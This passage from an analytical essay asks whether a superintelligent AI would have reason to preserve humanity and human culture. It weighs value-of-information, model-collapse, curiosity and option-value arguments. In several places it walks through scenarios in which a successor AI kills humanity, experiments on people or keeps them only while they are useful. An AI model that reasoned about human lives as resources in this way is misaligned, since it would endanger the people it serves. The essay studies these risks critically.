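According to Zhang, Google DeepMind's Tom Zahavy has argued that language models can't yet make a leap like Einstein's because such leaps start from a single awkward fact, not a mass of data. Zahavy made the argument in January 2026, before most of the year's mathematical results. Those results weaken it but don't fully answer it, because someone had already posed the problems, whereas Einstein also had to decide which problem was worth solving. Even complete success on Hassabis's test would leave a gap in the reply from regeneration. The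 model would have drawn on Newton, Maxwell and everyone else who wrote before 1911, so finding general relativity would show that a few years of history were replaceable, given all the years before them.

### Songs, and the sameness of AI output

The only test of a song is whether it does its job, since nobody can check it the way a computer checks a proof. The music experiment by Salganik and colleagues suggests that many middling songs could fill the same place in the charts. Machines can already write substitutes that some readers find passable. In a 2024 study by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery, non-experts couldn't tell ChatGPT's poems from those of famous poets, and on average they rated ChatGPT's higher. But ChatGPT was imitating those poets' styles, so its poems depended on their work.

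A whole culture's songs and stories are harder to replace than any one of them, because their variety is part of their value. The evidence suggests that current AI would not reproduce that variety. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues had 25 language models each write 50 metaphors about time. Most of the answers compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. In another test, two models from the same company wrote the same motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

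Jiang and colleagues measured how similar the answers were with software that turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists. Different models' answers to the same request had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, where 1 means identical.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) that this measurement exaggerates the effect, because two answers to the same request share a topic and format even when their ideas differ. They found that between 20% and 32% of pairs of answers with different ideas scored above 0.8, the level Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. Pairs from the original study passed that level two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains.

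Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the time experiment with 15 newer models. The river appeared in 80.5% of 750 answers. The other answers were more varied than the original study suggested, and included sculptors, pickpockets and a glacier. Different prompts reliably increased the variety.

The original study did not compare the models with people, who have described time as a river since at least Marcus Aurelius. *We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) compared 102 people with 22 models on standard creativity tests, such as listing unusual uses for a fork. Individually, the models did as well as the people or better, but their answers were much more alike than the people's, even when each model came from a different company. Telling the models to be more creative made their answers slightly more varied, but the people's answers still varied more. *IDEAFix* (2026)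 reports a similar pattern, in which better prompts made single ideas more unusual but the models' ideas as a group remained similar.

The problem doesn't seem to be going away as models improve. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. The average distance between answers from different companies' models, where 0 means identical, fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 when the task was to find unusual uses for objects, but only from about 0.34 to 0.32 on a wider range of requests. Patel and colleagues took one answer per model for each request, and they can't say whether the cause is shared training data, models learning from one another's output or something else.

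The similarity of today's chatbots is a problem for the view that present AI systems could replace human culture as a source of variety, but less so for MIRI's suggestion that a superintelligence could design minds more varied than ours. The chatbots learned from overlapping collections of human text, and their developers trained them towards similar goals. A superintelligence aiming for variety could build minds differently. The chatbots' similarity therefore doesn't rule out MIRI's suggestion, though nobody has shown that such an attempt would succeed.

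Language models also aren't evidence that culture could be regenerated from nothing. Wolfram observes that an untrained neural network with the same structure as ChatGPT would still produce text, but not text that means anything to us. Training adds the human history contained in billions of web pages. AlphaZero, the important exception, learned without human games, but it had a rule for deciding who had won. For songs, the closest thing to such a rule is the response of listeners. A superintelligence writing songs for humans would therefore need human listeners or a good record of them, though it would need neither to write music only for itself.

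### The abolition of slavery

Moral progress might be a result of history that nobody would want to lose. Slavery existed in most large societies for thousands of years, but no country now permits it by law. Mauritania was the last to abolish it, in 1981. It is unclear whether a different history would also have led to abolition.

William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that slavery might not have been abolished had history gone differently. He draws on the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, who traces the British campaign against the slave trade to particular people and to political circumstances around the American Revolution. Other countries followed quickly, but Britain pressured many of them with treaties and its navy, so, as with simultaneous discoveries, the cases aren't independent evidence of convergence. A more independent case is the Chinese emperor Wang Mang's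 ban on buying and selling slaves in the year 9, which he withdrew three years later.

The idea that slavery is wrong is much easier to regenerate than the practice of living without slavery. Gregory of Nyssa, a bishop in what is now Turkey, condemned slave-owning in a fourth-century sermon, some 1,400 years before the British campaign against the slave trade. A superintelligence could write a better sermon in a moment. It took far longer to develop the practice, including laws, courts willing to enforce them and a public that would no longer tolerate the trade.

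Whether the idea that slavery is wrong is itself convergent depends on a dispute in moral philosophy. If there are moral facts that any sufficiently good reasoner would discover, a successor could discover this one without us, as it could a theorem. If moral judgements instead express the attitudes of creatures with a particular history, an agent with a different history might never arrive at the idea.

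Whether morality consists of facts or attitudes, a successor indifferent to human welfare would not have much reason to keep people alive. It could reach moral facts by reasoning and read about attitudes in a book. A planet of machines that owned no slaves would satisfy the rule against slavery, and so would an empty planet. Abolition has no substitute only if the purpose is for actual people to be free, and a successor with that purpose already cares about human welfare.

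### What a witness saw

Samuel Pepys records in his diary for September 1666 that he buried his Parmesan cheese in a garden to save it from the Great Fire of London. Daniel Defoe's *A Journal of the Plague Year* (1722) reads like the memoir of a man who stayed in London during the plague of 1665, when Defoe was about five. Defoe may help a reader imagine the city in those years as well as Pepys does, but no novelist could have worked out what Pepys did with his cheese without a record of it.

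The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, makes this limit exact. Let *X* be an event, *Y* all the surviving evidence of it, and *Z* anything computed from *Y* without other access to *X*. Then *I*(*X*; *Z*), the average number of bits that *Z* reveals about *X*, can't be greater than *I*(*X*; *Y*), the average number that *Y* reveals. A superintelligence might notice clues that every historian had missed, but it couldn't recover a detail that left no trace, just as it couldn't recover the lost coin flips.

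The argument that a superintelligence could regenerate culture is strongest for theorems and techniques, because it wouldn't need to keep people or their writings once it could do the work itself. The argument is plausible for a single song but unproven for the variety of a whole culture. It fails for testimony, because a substitute for a diary can only repeat or guess at what the witness knew. But written testimony is also the easiest part of culture to store. Samuel Pepys died in 1703, and his diary is still in a library in Cambridge. Living people are therefore irreplaceable as witnesses only for what they remember and haven't recorded.

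## What the information would be worth to a superintelligence

A successor could lose information that nobody could ever recover or replace, such as the order of the cards in yesterday's poker games, and be no worse off. So P4, the premise that a superintelligence has reason to want the results of human history more than the resources needed to keep them, needs separate support.

Decision theorists measure what information is worth by its effect on decisions. The value of information is how much better an agent expects to do if it can learn something before it acts. Let *U*(*a*, *s*) be how well act *a* turns out when the world is in state *s*, and let *m* be the message the agent might receive. Then:

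value of information = E[ max over *a* of E(*U* | *m*) ] − max over *a* of E(*U*)

E is the expected value. The first term is the value the agent expects if it can choose the best act for each message, and the second is the value it expects if it has to choose without a message.

Suppose a successor's probe reaches an inhabited planet and must either greet the inhabitants or hide. Greeting them is worth 100 if they are peaceful and −100 if they are hostile, while hiding is worth 0. The successor thinks there is a 60% chance that they are peaceful. Without more information it should greet them, since the expected value is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20. Now suppose that studying human history would let the successor judge whether the inhabitants are peaceful or hostile, and that it would be right 80% of the time in either case. If it greets them only when it judges them peaceful, the expected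 value is 0.6 × 0.8 × 100 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 100 = 40, so the study is worth 40 − 20 = 20.

| How often the verdict is right | What the successor expects | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60 | 40 |
| 80% | 40 | 20 |
| 60% | 20 | 0 |

A verdict that is right 60% of the time gives the successor some information, because a verdict of "hostile" lowers the chance that the inhabitants are peaceful from 60% to 50%. But at 50%, greeting them is still no worse than hiding, so the successor never has a reason to change its plan, and the information is worth nothing to it.

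These figures don't depend on how much computation human history took or whether anyone could recover it. Those facts determine whether the successor could get the information back later, which matters only if the information is worth something. Writers who think it would be have proposed four motives for keeping it: learning, forecasting aliens, curiosity and keeping options open.

### Humanity as training data

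*Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation* treats humanity as a scarce source of patterns to learn from. The essay imagines an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips and might one day meet another that wants to fill it with screwdrivers. Some pattern in human civilisation might help the first AI win, so destroying humanity would be self-sabotage. A comment below the essay compares interfering with humans to training a language model on text that other language models wrote.

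*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) showed that models get worse when each generation learns from the output of the one before, an effect called model collapse. The models lose the rarest material first. Suppose one sentence in a million mentions a village custom. A sample of a million sentences has about a 37% chance of leaving the custom out, and if the next model learns only from that sample, no later model can bring it back.

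In their main experiment, Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write continuations of them, trained the next model on those continuations, and so on. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the early models wrote inaccurately about churches, and the fifth generation wrote about something that had been "translated into more than 100" languages. But when the researchers kept a random 10% of the original articles in each round of training, the models became only slightly worse.

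This may support the essay less than it first seems to. An AI that learned only from its own simulations might forget everything unusual about the world, but later work suggests it would only have to keep its old data to avoid this.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained a series of small language models on children's stories. Errors rose with every generation when each model's stories replaced the previous ones as training data, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old. A simplified mathematical model shows why. If the first generation's error is 1 and data are replaced, each later generation adds another 1, so the error after 100 generations is 100. If data accumulate, the *i*th generation adds only 1/*i*², and the total 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.64.

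GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories in this experiment. So keeping a fixed collection of stories prevented collapse, and the models needed no new human writing.

Keeping the originals didn't preserve everything, though. In a test with pictures of faces, the models that accumulated data still varied major features such as gender but stopped generating glasses and other accessories. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers and found eight different definitions of model collapse. One group looked at a graph of an image model's errors doubling and then levelling off and called it collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues disagreed because they reserved the word for errors that grow without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the catastrophic versions mostly depend on developers deleting all their old data, which developers don't do, but that the loss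 of rare material is a real threat.

Some theoretical results suggest a greater risk from synthetic data. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that even 0.1% of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites another proof that training stays stable only if the share of real data is high enough. A successor could avoid both problems by filtering out synthetic text or producing less of it. *Context Collapse* recommends preserving the original human-written collection as an archive and adding to it.

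An AI can also learn from its own output if something checks that output. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an image generator that was trained on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained for 40 rounds on its own digits, after a verifier had rejected the bad ones. By the end, its digits looked about as good as those of a generator trained on 60,000 real images. But the generator gradually takes on the verifier's standards, so a biased verifier eventually stops or reverses the improvement.

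AlphaZero could learn from its own games without collapsing because the rules of chess are an unbiased verifier. Proof checkers serve the same purpose in mathematics, as do experiments in physics. A superintelligence would need humans, or records of them, only to check its beliefs about humans.

Human culture is also a series of learners trained on one another's output, since children learn to speak from people who learned the same way. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* gives a mathematical model in which such a series can settle into a stable structure instead of degrading. Its networks are much simpler than real ones, so the result is only weak evidence that collapse can be avoided in other ways too.

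Research on model collapse is therefore a good reason to keep an archive. It doesn't show that a successor would need living people, because the remedy in each experiment was old data or a check on new data. The only thing living people would add to an archive is information about what people do next. But that information could mostly improve decisions about how to deal with people. A successor that had killed everyone would no longer face those decisions, so it would have little use for the information.

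### Advice from different minds

Humans might also be useful as thinkers. In *The Earthling's Secret Weapon*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2016) argues that people owe their success less to individual intelligence than to cumulative culture, the store of skills that each generation inherits and improves. In 1846 two well-equipped British ships became stuck in the ice at King William Island in the Arctic, and every member of the expedition died. About fifty years later, Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island and survived because the Netsilik Inuit taught him how. The British sailors were no less intelligent than the Inuit, but they couldn't work out what the Inuit had developed over generations.

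Levy accepts that AIs could learn all this from our books and build a culture of their own. He thinks they could then do without us if the world stopped changing, but in a changing world their culture would need to keep developing, and culture develops better when people disagree. People are bad at finding faults in their favourite theories but good at finding them in other people's, so a group with varied opinions can reason well even if each member is biased. Levy concludes that AIs would have reason to keep humans flourishing as a source of different views.

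The value of human advice is one of the few arguments for keeping people alive in good conditions, since unhappy captives would presumably be poor advisers. The argument depends on how often that advice would change what a superintelligence did. Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions correctly 99% of the time and each human adviser does so 60% of the time. If everyone's errors are independent and both answers are equally likely beforehand, each human who disagrees with the AI multiplies the odds against its answer by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The AI starts with odds of 99 to 1 in its favor, so the humans who disagree must outnumber those who agree by at least 12 before it should change its mind.

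Even among billions of people, errors are far from independent, because people copy one another, as the participants in the music download experiment did. If a million people share a mistake because they read it in the same place, their combined advice is worth about as much as one person's.

Levy says human culture will be worth more to AIs if we don't fall too far behind them in ability, and hopes we can keep up by adopting their innovations. MIRI is less hopeful, pointing out that a human and a chess program together now play worse than the program alone, and that doctors who use AI for diagnosis often do worse than the AI by itself. In these cases human advice has negative value because people sometimes overrule better judgements. A superintelligence could avoid this harm by ignoring bad advice, which would then be worth nothing to it.

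Levy also admits that AIs might simulate a variety of views, but he thinks it may be more efficient to use the variety that already exists. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, offer some evidence on both points. They divided a fixed collection of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model, then had each group train on its own pooled output for ten rounds. A single model did best for the first few rounds, but a group of four did best over all ten. Diversity also helped more than mixing in 10% of the original text.

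Levy seems right that diversity is useful, at least for models a tiny fraction of the size of today's best. But Hodel and West produced that diversity by giving identical models different parts of the same text. If the method works for larger systems, a successor could get varied advisers by dividing an archive among identical models. The uniformity of today's chatbots supports Levy's argument, though perhaps only for now.

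### Forecasting aliens

A superintelligence might expect to meet aliens one day, and humans are its only example of a technological species that evolved. The reader who raised this motive in the 2012 LessWrong exchange thought it would apply even to an AI that wanted only gold atoms. He or she did not think it would apply to every superintelligence, or even to 99% of those likely to be built. Chakrabarti (2025), in an open letter asking future AIs to spare life on Earth, also suggests humans could be a useful source of data for an AI that meets other biological intelligences.

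Aliens could be dangerous, so even slightly better forecasts would be valuable. In the example of the probe, each percentage point of accuracy above 60 adds 1 to the value. The other participants in the exchange mostly granted that human history would be relevant. They objected that further study would yield less and less.

One participant thought that a single generation of humans would provide more than enough data. The reader who had proposed the motive estimated that humans would provide enough material for billions of years of study. Another participant replied that an inexhaustible supply of material would not be reason enough, because studying humans would also have to be a better use of resources than anything else the AI could do.

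More data about humans would probably bring diminishing returns, because halving the error in an average usually takes four times as many observations. A superintelligence that wanted to know about aliens would have a worse problem, since all its observations would come from one species on one planet. However carefully it studied humans, it couldn't learn from them which human traits are common among intelligent species and which are peculiar to us. It would learn more about that by studying a second intelligent species than from another thousand years of human history.

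The participants in the exchange suggested other things to study. The AIs themselves would be more varied than humans, and their history would be available anyway. Animals could give evidence about evolution. A successor could also design new life forms to test particular hypotheses, or raise groups of humans under different conditions, whereas history is a single uncontrolled experiment. The proponent answered that leaving out human history would omit the most interesting part of the AI's own origins. That is a fair reason to include human history, but not to devote a planet to it.

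Raising humans for experiments would also be very bad for those humans. To learn how our ancestors behaved under famine, for example, the successor would have to put people through one. As one participant pointed out, an interest in predicting how aliens behave does nothing to protect the length or quality of people's lives.

Writers on extraterrestrial life have applied the same idea to us. In 1987 the astronomer Martyn Fogg proposed the interdict hypothesis, that old civilisations settled the galaxy long ago and agreed to leave planets like Earth alone because knowledge had become the resource they valued most. William Lane, in *Self-Preservation and Information*, argues that an advanced alien civilisation would pursue self-preservation and information whatever its ultimate goals were. These proposals would explain why we haven't seen any aliens, but so would the absence of any nearby.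 They are more plausible for distant observers with many other planets than for a superintelligence that begins on Earth. Lane's two goals can also conflict, because a young civilisation worth watching may become a threat.

MIRI describes a stranger way that aliens could make human culture valuable. A superintelligence might keep records of us, meet a distant alien civilisation and sell it a copy. It would need only the records to do this. The aliens might then run digital humans for their own purposes. MIRI calls this the most plausible story it knows in which humanity goes on living after such an AI takes over, but does not consider it a happy ending.

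### Curiosity

An AI could want information because it is useful for something else or because it enjoys learning for its own sake. If it wants information only because it is useful, curiosity adds nothing to the value of information as defined above. MIRI observes that chess programs win without feeling a drive to win, and that a superintelligence could likewise test hypotheses without being fascinated. The rest of the case for curiosity therefore concerns an AI that has curiosity as a goal.

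The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has worked on such AIs since about 1990. In BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, an interview, he describes curious agents as ones that invent experiments to find out something they didn't know about how the world works. His formal theory rewards an agent for compression progress, meaning the number of bits it saves when it learns to describe its observations more briefly. The following figures are invented, but they show how the reward works for four recordings of a million bits each:

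| Recording | Bits needed before learning | Bits needed after learning | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| A song the agent knows by heart | 20,000 | 20,000 | 0 |
| A new song in a style it can learn | 300,000 | 200,000 | 100,000 |
| Output of a random-number generator whose seed it then discovers | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 999,000 |

The theory explains why neither static nor an overfamiliar song is interesting, and it seems to favour humans, who keep producing new songs. According to *Taking the AI's Perspective*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Schmidhuber concluded that AIs would be fascinated by humanity and protect it. The supplement's reply, in the last row of the table, is that an AI could build huge numbers of devices that turn a short seed into complicated output, then reveal each seed to itself. Yudkowsky raised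 this objection with Schmidhuber at a conference in 2009.

A designer could try to prevent that trick by rewarding only patterns that apply to many different observations. General laws of human behaviour would then score well, but the AI could learn most of them from a sample of people. Once it had learned them, they would earn no further reward, like the song the agent knows by heart.

Schmidhuber's later statements give less reason to expect a superintelligence to be fascinated by humans. In the BCG interview, he says that superintelligent AIs will mostly be interested in one another, just as frogs are mostly interested in other frogs. He finds this reassuring because people have little interest in ants, yet there are still plenty of them. But ants survive because getting rid of them would take a lot of effort for little gain, and builders don't check a site for nests before they start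 work. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he also says that attempts to make all AIs friendly "seem doomed", since many users will give them goals that conflict with ours.

Elon Musk based a safety plan on curiosity when he founded the AI company xAI in 2023. He wanted an AI that was "maximally curious" and "maximally truth-seeking", and expected it to favour people because "humanity is just much more interesting than not". He added that "Earth is vastly more interesting than Mars". He preferred this to programming morality into an AI, which would raise the question of whose morality to use. Yudkowsky and Soares still give truth and curiosity as the company's plan in the supplement to their 2025 book.

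Scott Alexander answered Musk in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He wrote that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but "this rarely ends well for the ...". A curious AI might make half of humanity miserable to have a control group. It might also dissect a few thousand people, work out the general principles, and then run simulations that use few resources. Even if it found human flourishing interesting for a while, it would eventually move on to studying something else.

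Alexander also doubted that anyone could train an AI to have the right kind of curiosity. An AI that wanted to know the position of every atom in the solar system would explore well at first. Once it was powerful enough, it might destroy the solar system, because an empty one is easy to know completely. Another AI might prefer random noise to people because noise is more complex by some formal definitions. Two of Benthall's formulas for logical depth had the same problem, since they would have rewarded a machine for erasing humanity.

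Yudkowsky and Soares give the general form of this objection in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, another part of the supplement. Their example is an AI that loves symmetry. Humans are symmetrical and make symmetrical things such as car wheels, but the atoms in a human body could form something much more symmetrical. Even if the AI favoured human bodies, it could clone the most symmetrical person alive, get rid of everybody else, and store the clones wherever they took up the least room. Healthy, free people would survive only if keeping people were the best use of the resources they occupy, and keeping them healthy and free served the AI's purpose best. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this wildly unlikely unless the AI cares about people directly.

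They compare it to chicken farming. Chickens are still the most efficient way to make eggs, so there are billions of them, but farms keep many in terrible conditions. Breeders have also changed the birds, from a wild ancestor that lays perhaps 10 to 15 eggs a year to a commercial hen that lays about 300. There was so much room for improvement because nobody had selected the wild bird for laying.

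Humans would probably be like the wild bird. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, not for being interesting to a machine, so we are very unlikely to be the most interesting thing a superintelligence could make from the same materials. A commenter on the complexity-preservation essay suggested possible improvements, including enslaved humans forced to be creative, more compliant genetically engineered organisms, and a carefully designed chaotic machine.

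This applies less well to human culture than to human bodies. Novelists and game designers do try to interest people, and audiences have been choosing between songs and stories for thousands of years. If a superintelligence that learned from human writing ended up with tastes close to ours, human works might well interest it, though it would still have to prefer them to works it made for itself.

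The efficiency objection also assumes that the AI pursues its goal to the limit. An AI that was satisfied with a reasonably interesting universe might leave humanity alone, since we are already here and replacing us would take effort. An AI with many weak preferences also wouldn't have to use the whole Earth for one of them. Nobody knows what a superintelligence's goals would be like, so the objection can't prove that a curious one would destroy us, only that being interesting wouldn't protect us from an AI that wanted to make every planet it controlled as interesting as possible.

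### Keeping the option open

The fourth motive is option value, the benefit of leaving a choice open until more is known. Killing everyone can't be undone, so even a successor that knew of no use for people might keep them in case it needed them later.

Let *p* be the chance that the successor later finds a use for what it has kept, *V* the value of that use, and *c* the value of everything the successor gives up to keep it, including other uses of the same resources. Keeping it is worthwhile if *pV* is greater than *c*. If there is one chance in a thousand of a use worth 1,000,000, *pV* is 1,000, so the successor should give up 10 to keep an archive but not 5,000 to keep a living population.

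Several people have put this argument to future AIs directly. Alexey Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* (2017) addresses an AI that is still improving itself and offers about 40 reasons to preserve humans. Most of them resemble Pascal's wager, since they rely on a small chance of a large gain or loss. In 2023 James D. Miller, Olle Häggström, Roman Yampolskiy and Alexander Miller published a similar letter on LessWrong, which Chakrabarti's letter revises. Both letters begin with option value. An AI that plans to turn whole planets into computers should expect to learn much more than it knows now, and some of what it learns might make it glad that it had kept us.

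Turchin argues that *c* is tiny, and puts the expected utility of human atoms to an AI at less than one ten-billionth. All the people alive weigh about 400 million tonnes, less than a ten-trillionth of the Earth's mass. But people can't live without farmland, air and sunlight, so *c* has to include what the successor could have done with those resources.

The chance *p* will also change. One reader answered the 2023 letter in the role of an AI that wanted only to make squiggles. He wrote that the AI would probably keep humans while it was unsure whether they could help, but that it would eventually work out the best strategy, so its uncertainty wouldn't protect them for long.

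A numerical example shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose keeping humanity uses resources worth 50 a century, there is one chance in a thousand that a use worth 1,000,000 exists, and a century of study would find such a use 99% of the time. Keeping humanity for the first century is worthwhile because the expected gain is 0.001 × 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990. If the successor finds nothing in that century, the chance that a use exists falls to about one in 100,000 by Bayes's rule. *pV* is then only 10, which is less than 50, so the successor should stop keeping humanity. The "century" stands for however long the study takes, and a superintelligence might need much less than 100 years.

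A defender can answer this with irreducibility. If no shortcut can predict the successor's own development, it can't know now what it will want to know in a million years, so *p* may never reach zero. With a long enough future, *V* might be so large that even a tiny *p* is enough. If *V* is 10²⁰ and *p* is 10⁻¹⁵, *pV* is still 100,000.

But a tiny chance of a huge effect can also be a reason not to keep humans. Humans who built one superintelligence might build another, and the second might attack the first. If the chance of that is also 10⁻¹⁵ and the loss would be 2 × 10²⁰, then keeping humans does more harm than good on average. Nobody can reliably estimate chances this small, and the answer depends on which is larger. The complexity-preservation essay avoids the problem by assuming that the successor has already made itself safe from humans.

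Option value would justify keeping people alive only if that were also better than preserving the same options with fewer resources. The letters come close to suggesting such an alternative when they ask an AI that has decided to kill us to make sure first that it can bring us back. If records and DNA would serve for 90% of the possible uses, they provide 900 of the 1,000 in expected value in the first example. Living people add the other 100, so they are worth keeping only if that takes less than 100 more in resources than keeping the records. The letters warn that resurrected humans would be less inclined to trust the AI. This could matter if it wanted their cooperation, though an AI that controlled the records could perhaps choose what those humans remembered.

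Even if the option-value argument works, it supports a delay more than a permanent reprieve. Chakrabarti accepts this and says the letter seeks only a deferral, "perhaps for hundreds of human years". A delay that long would still matter a great deal to the people alive during it.

A reader of Turchin's message raised a different objection, that people who argue for their own survival are obviously biased, so an AI should give their arguments little weight. Turchin replied that an offer can be good whatever the motive behind it. In any case, a superintelligence could presumably think of all these arguments itself. Miller's group and Chakrabarti hope instead to influence AIs earlier, by getting their letters into the text AIs learn from. If that succeeded, it might be because training had given the AI some regard for people, whether or not *pV* ever exceeded *c*.

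## Whether a successor would value works it judged inferior

Even a successor that enjoyed art and wanted to learn might have no use for human works if it could make better ones. It might write greater tragedies than *Hamlet*, prove deeper theorems than any human mathematician and work out a fairer ethics than any human philosopher. Human works might then seem to it like a child's first drawings. But parents keep their children's drawings for reasons other than skill, and a successor might likewise value human works it judged inferior.

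The proofs of 2026 make it easy to grant that AI will surpass human mathematics, but the evidence for writing is mixed. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) had 28 writers from Master of Fine Arts programmes compete with three language models at imitating 50 acclaimed authors. Expert judges, judging blind, preferred the human versions 82.7% of the time when the models had only a prompt. After the researchers trained the models further on the authors' complete works, the experts preferred the AI versions 62% of the time. The models overtook the writers only after this further training on human books, but a successor could learn from the books and then discard them.

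It is also unclear what "better" means. Aaronson imagines an AI that studies the Beatles' records and produces 5,000 more songs like "Yesterday". Those songs would match the band's technique, but the Beatles also changed what listeners wanted, and people now judge music partly by standards the band set. A successor could have its own standards, and nobody knows how it would judge human works by them. The worst case for the argument is that it would rank every human work below its own.

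### Quality, evidence and attachment

About five thousand years ago, somebody in the Mesopotamian city of Uruk pressed a grain account into a clay tablet. It records 29,086 measures of barley over 37 months and ends with the signs "Kushim", which may be a person's name or the title of an office. A spreadsheet would do the same job far better, but someone might still keep the tablet for any of three reasons.

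A clay tablet of barley accounts from Uruk could be valued on three grounds. The first is quality, meaning how well the tablet does what its maker wanted it to do. The second is its value as evidence about its makers. It shows how they wrote numbers and that some institution in Uruk tracked its barley for three years, and it may contain one of the oldest known personal names, Kushim. A scribe's mistake in addition would make the accounts worse but could make the evidence better, because it would show how the scribe calculated. The third ground is attachment to the particular object. Someone may want this piece of clay, and not just the information in it, because Kushim may have held it.

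| Ground for keeping the tablet | Would better accounts do instead? | Would a perfect duplicate do? |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Yes | Yes |
| Evidence about its makers | No | Yes, if its owner knows what it duplicates |
| Attachment | No | No |

Inferior quality removes only the first ground for valuing a work. However good a successor became at accounting, it would not learn from its own accounts what happened to the barley in Uruk. Humans similarly rely on Babylonian astronomers, who timed eclipses with water clocks much less accurate than a cheap wristwatch. Researchers still use those timings to measure how the Earth's rotation has slowed, because nobody timed the same eclipses more accurately.

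Even the first ground, quality, can apply to a work the successor ranks low. A reader who owns *War and Peace* may still enjoy a lesser novel, so the lesser work's value depends on how much it adds to what the reader already has. If *y* is everything the successor has made, *x* is a human work, and *V* is value to the successor, then *x* adds *V*(*x* and *y* together) − *V*(*y*), which can be positive even if *x* is much worse than anything in *y*. But if the successor could always write itself something better, it would never need to turn to human works, and the quality of *x* would add nothing.

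The other two grounds, evidence and attachment, don't give a successor a motive either. Evidence about Uruk matters only to an agent that wants to know about Uruk or can use the knowledge, and one more tablet adds little to the thousands of similar ones archaeologists already have. Something would also have to cause a successor to become attached to a work. Philosophers have mostly asked whether such attachment makes sense in people.

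### Why a perfect duplicate can be worth less

In *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011), the political philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that people have reason to keep an existing valuable thing even if they could replace it with something somewhat better. He thought that someone who would exchange it for anything slightly more valuable cares only about how much value there is and doesn't value the thing itself.

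Cohen distinguished two ways of valuing a thing for itself. A person can value a fine old building as the particular building it is, without any connection to it, or value something because of a personal connection, as Cohen valued an eraser he had used for decades. He thought a large enough improvement could justify replacing a thing valued in either way.

Cohen's view protects human culture less than it may seem to. It covers only things that already have value, so it could give a successor reason to preserve works it considered inferior, but not works it considered worthless. A personal connection also gives a reason only to whoever has it, so Cohen's attachment to his eraser gave nobody else a reason to care about it.

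Christopher Grau's *Irreplaceability and Unique Value* (2004) argues that a thing's history can make it irreplaceable even when its qualities can be duplicated. A perfect duplicate of a man's wife, with the same face, sense of humour and apparent memories, would not be the woman he married, and he could reasonably grieve for his wife even with the duplicate in the room. The philosopher Shelly Kagan gives the similar example of the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. Another pen from the same box might write equally well, but it wouldn't have that history.

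A machine could in principle build a duplicate of the Uruk tablet that no instrument could tell from the original. But the duplicate would still be new, and no improvement in technology could give it the original's history.

Erich Hatala Matthes accepts that history can make an object valuable but denies that this always makes it irreplaceable. In *History, Value, and Irreplaceability* (2013), he argues that historical objects give people a connection with the past that they couldn't otherwise have, but that another object with a suitable history can sometimes provide it too. If a museum lost Kushim's tablet and borrowed another from the same period, visitors would still see something a scribe in Uruk had made. On this view, a successor that valued human history could keep only a sample of historical objects.

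A simple calculation shows that attachment is coherent. Suppose an agent scores each object by its quality and adds 3 points if the object has a certain history. The original tablet has a quality of 10, so it scores 13. The agent will refuse to exchange it for a new object with a quality of 12 but will accept one with a quality of 14, much as Cohen allows. This is rational under the usual axioms of decision theory, which require preferences to be consistent (an agent that prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c* must also prefer *a* to *c*) but don't restrict what an agent may care about.

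For the same reason, the arguments of Cohen, Grau and Matthes also allow for an agent that gives no extra value to an object's history and would trade the tablet for anything slightly better. Such an agent makes no mistake that a philosopher could point out. The arguments therefore show that a superintelligence could value our works as particulars, but not that it is likely to. People probably become attached to particular things partly because evolution shaped them to care for particular children and partners. An AI would have to acquire this attitude in some other way, perhaps by learning from human writing.

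### How today's models judge human work

Language models are the closest thing to evidence about what an AI trained on human writing would prefer. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested whether models favour AI-written text when choosing between products, scientific papers and films. They had five models write their own versions of 109 product advertisements, 100 abstracts and 250 plot summaries written by humans. For the products, GPT-4 first reduced each human advertisement to a list of features, so that the models had the facts but not the prose. The same five models then chose between the human and AI versions, seeing each pair in both orders. Thirteen research assistants also chose between the human versions and those by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, without knowing who had written them.

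| What the text described | Author of the AI version | Models chose the AI version | People chose the AI version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 89% | 36% |
| Scientific papers | GPT-4 | 78% | 61% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 70% | 58% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% |
| Scientific papers | GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% |

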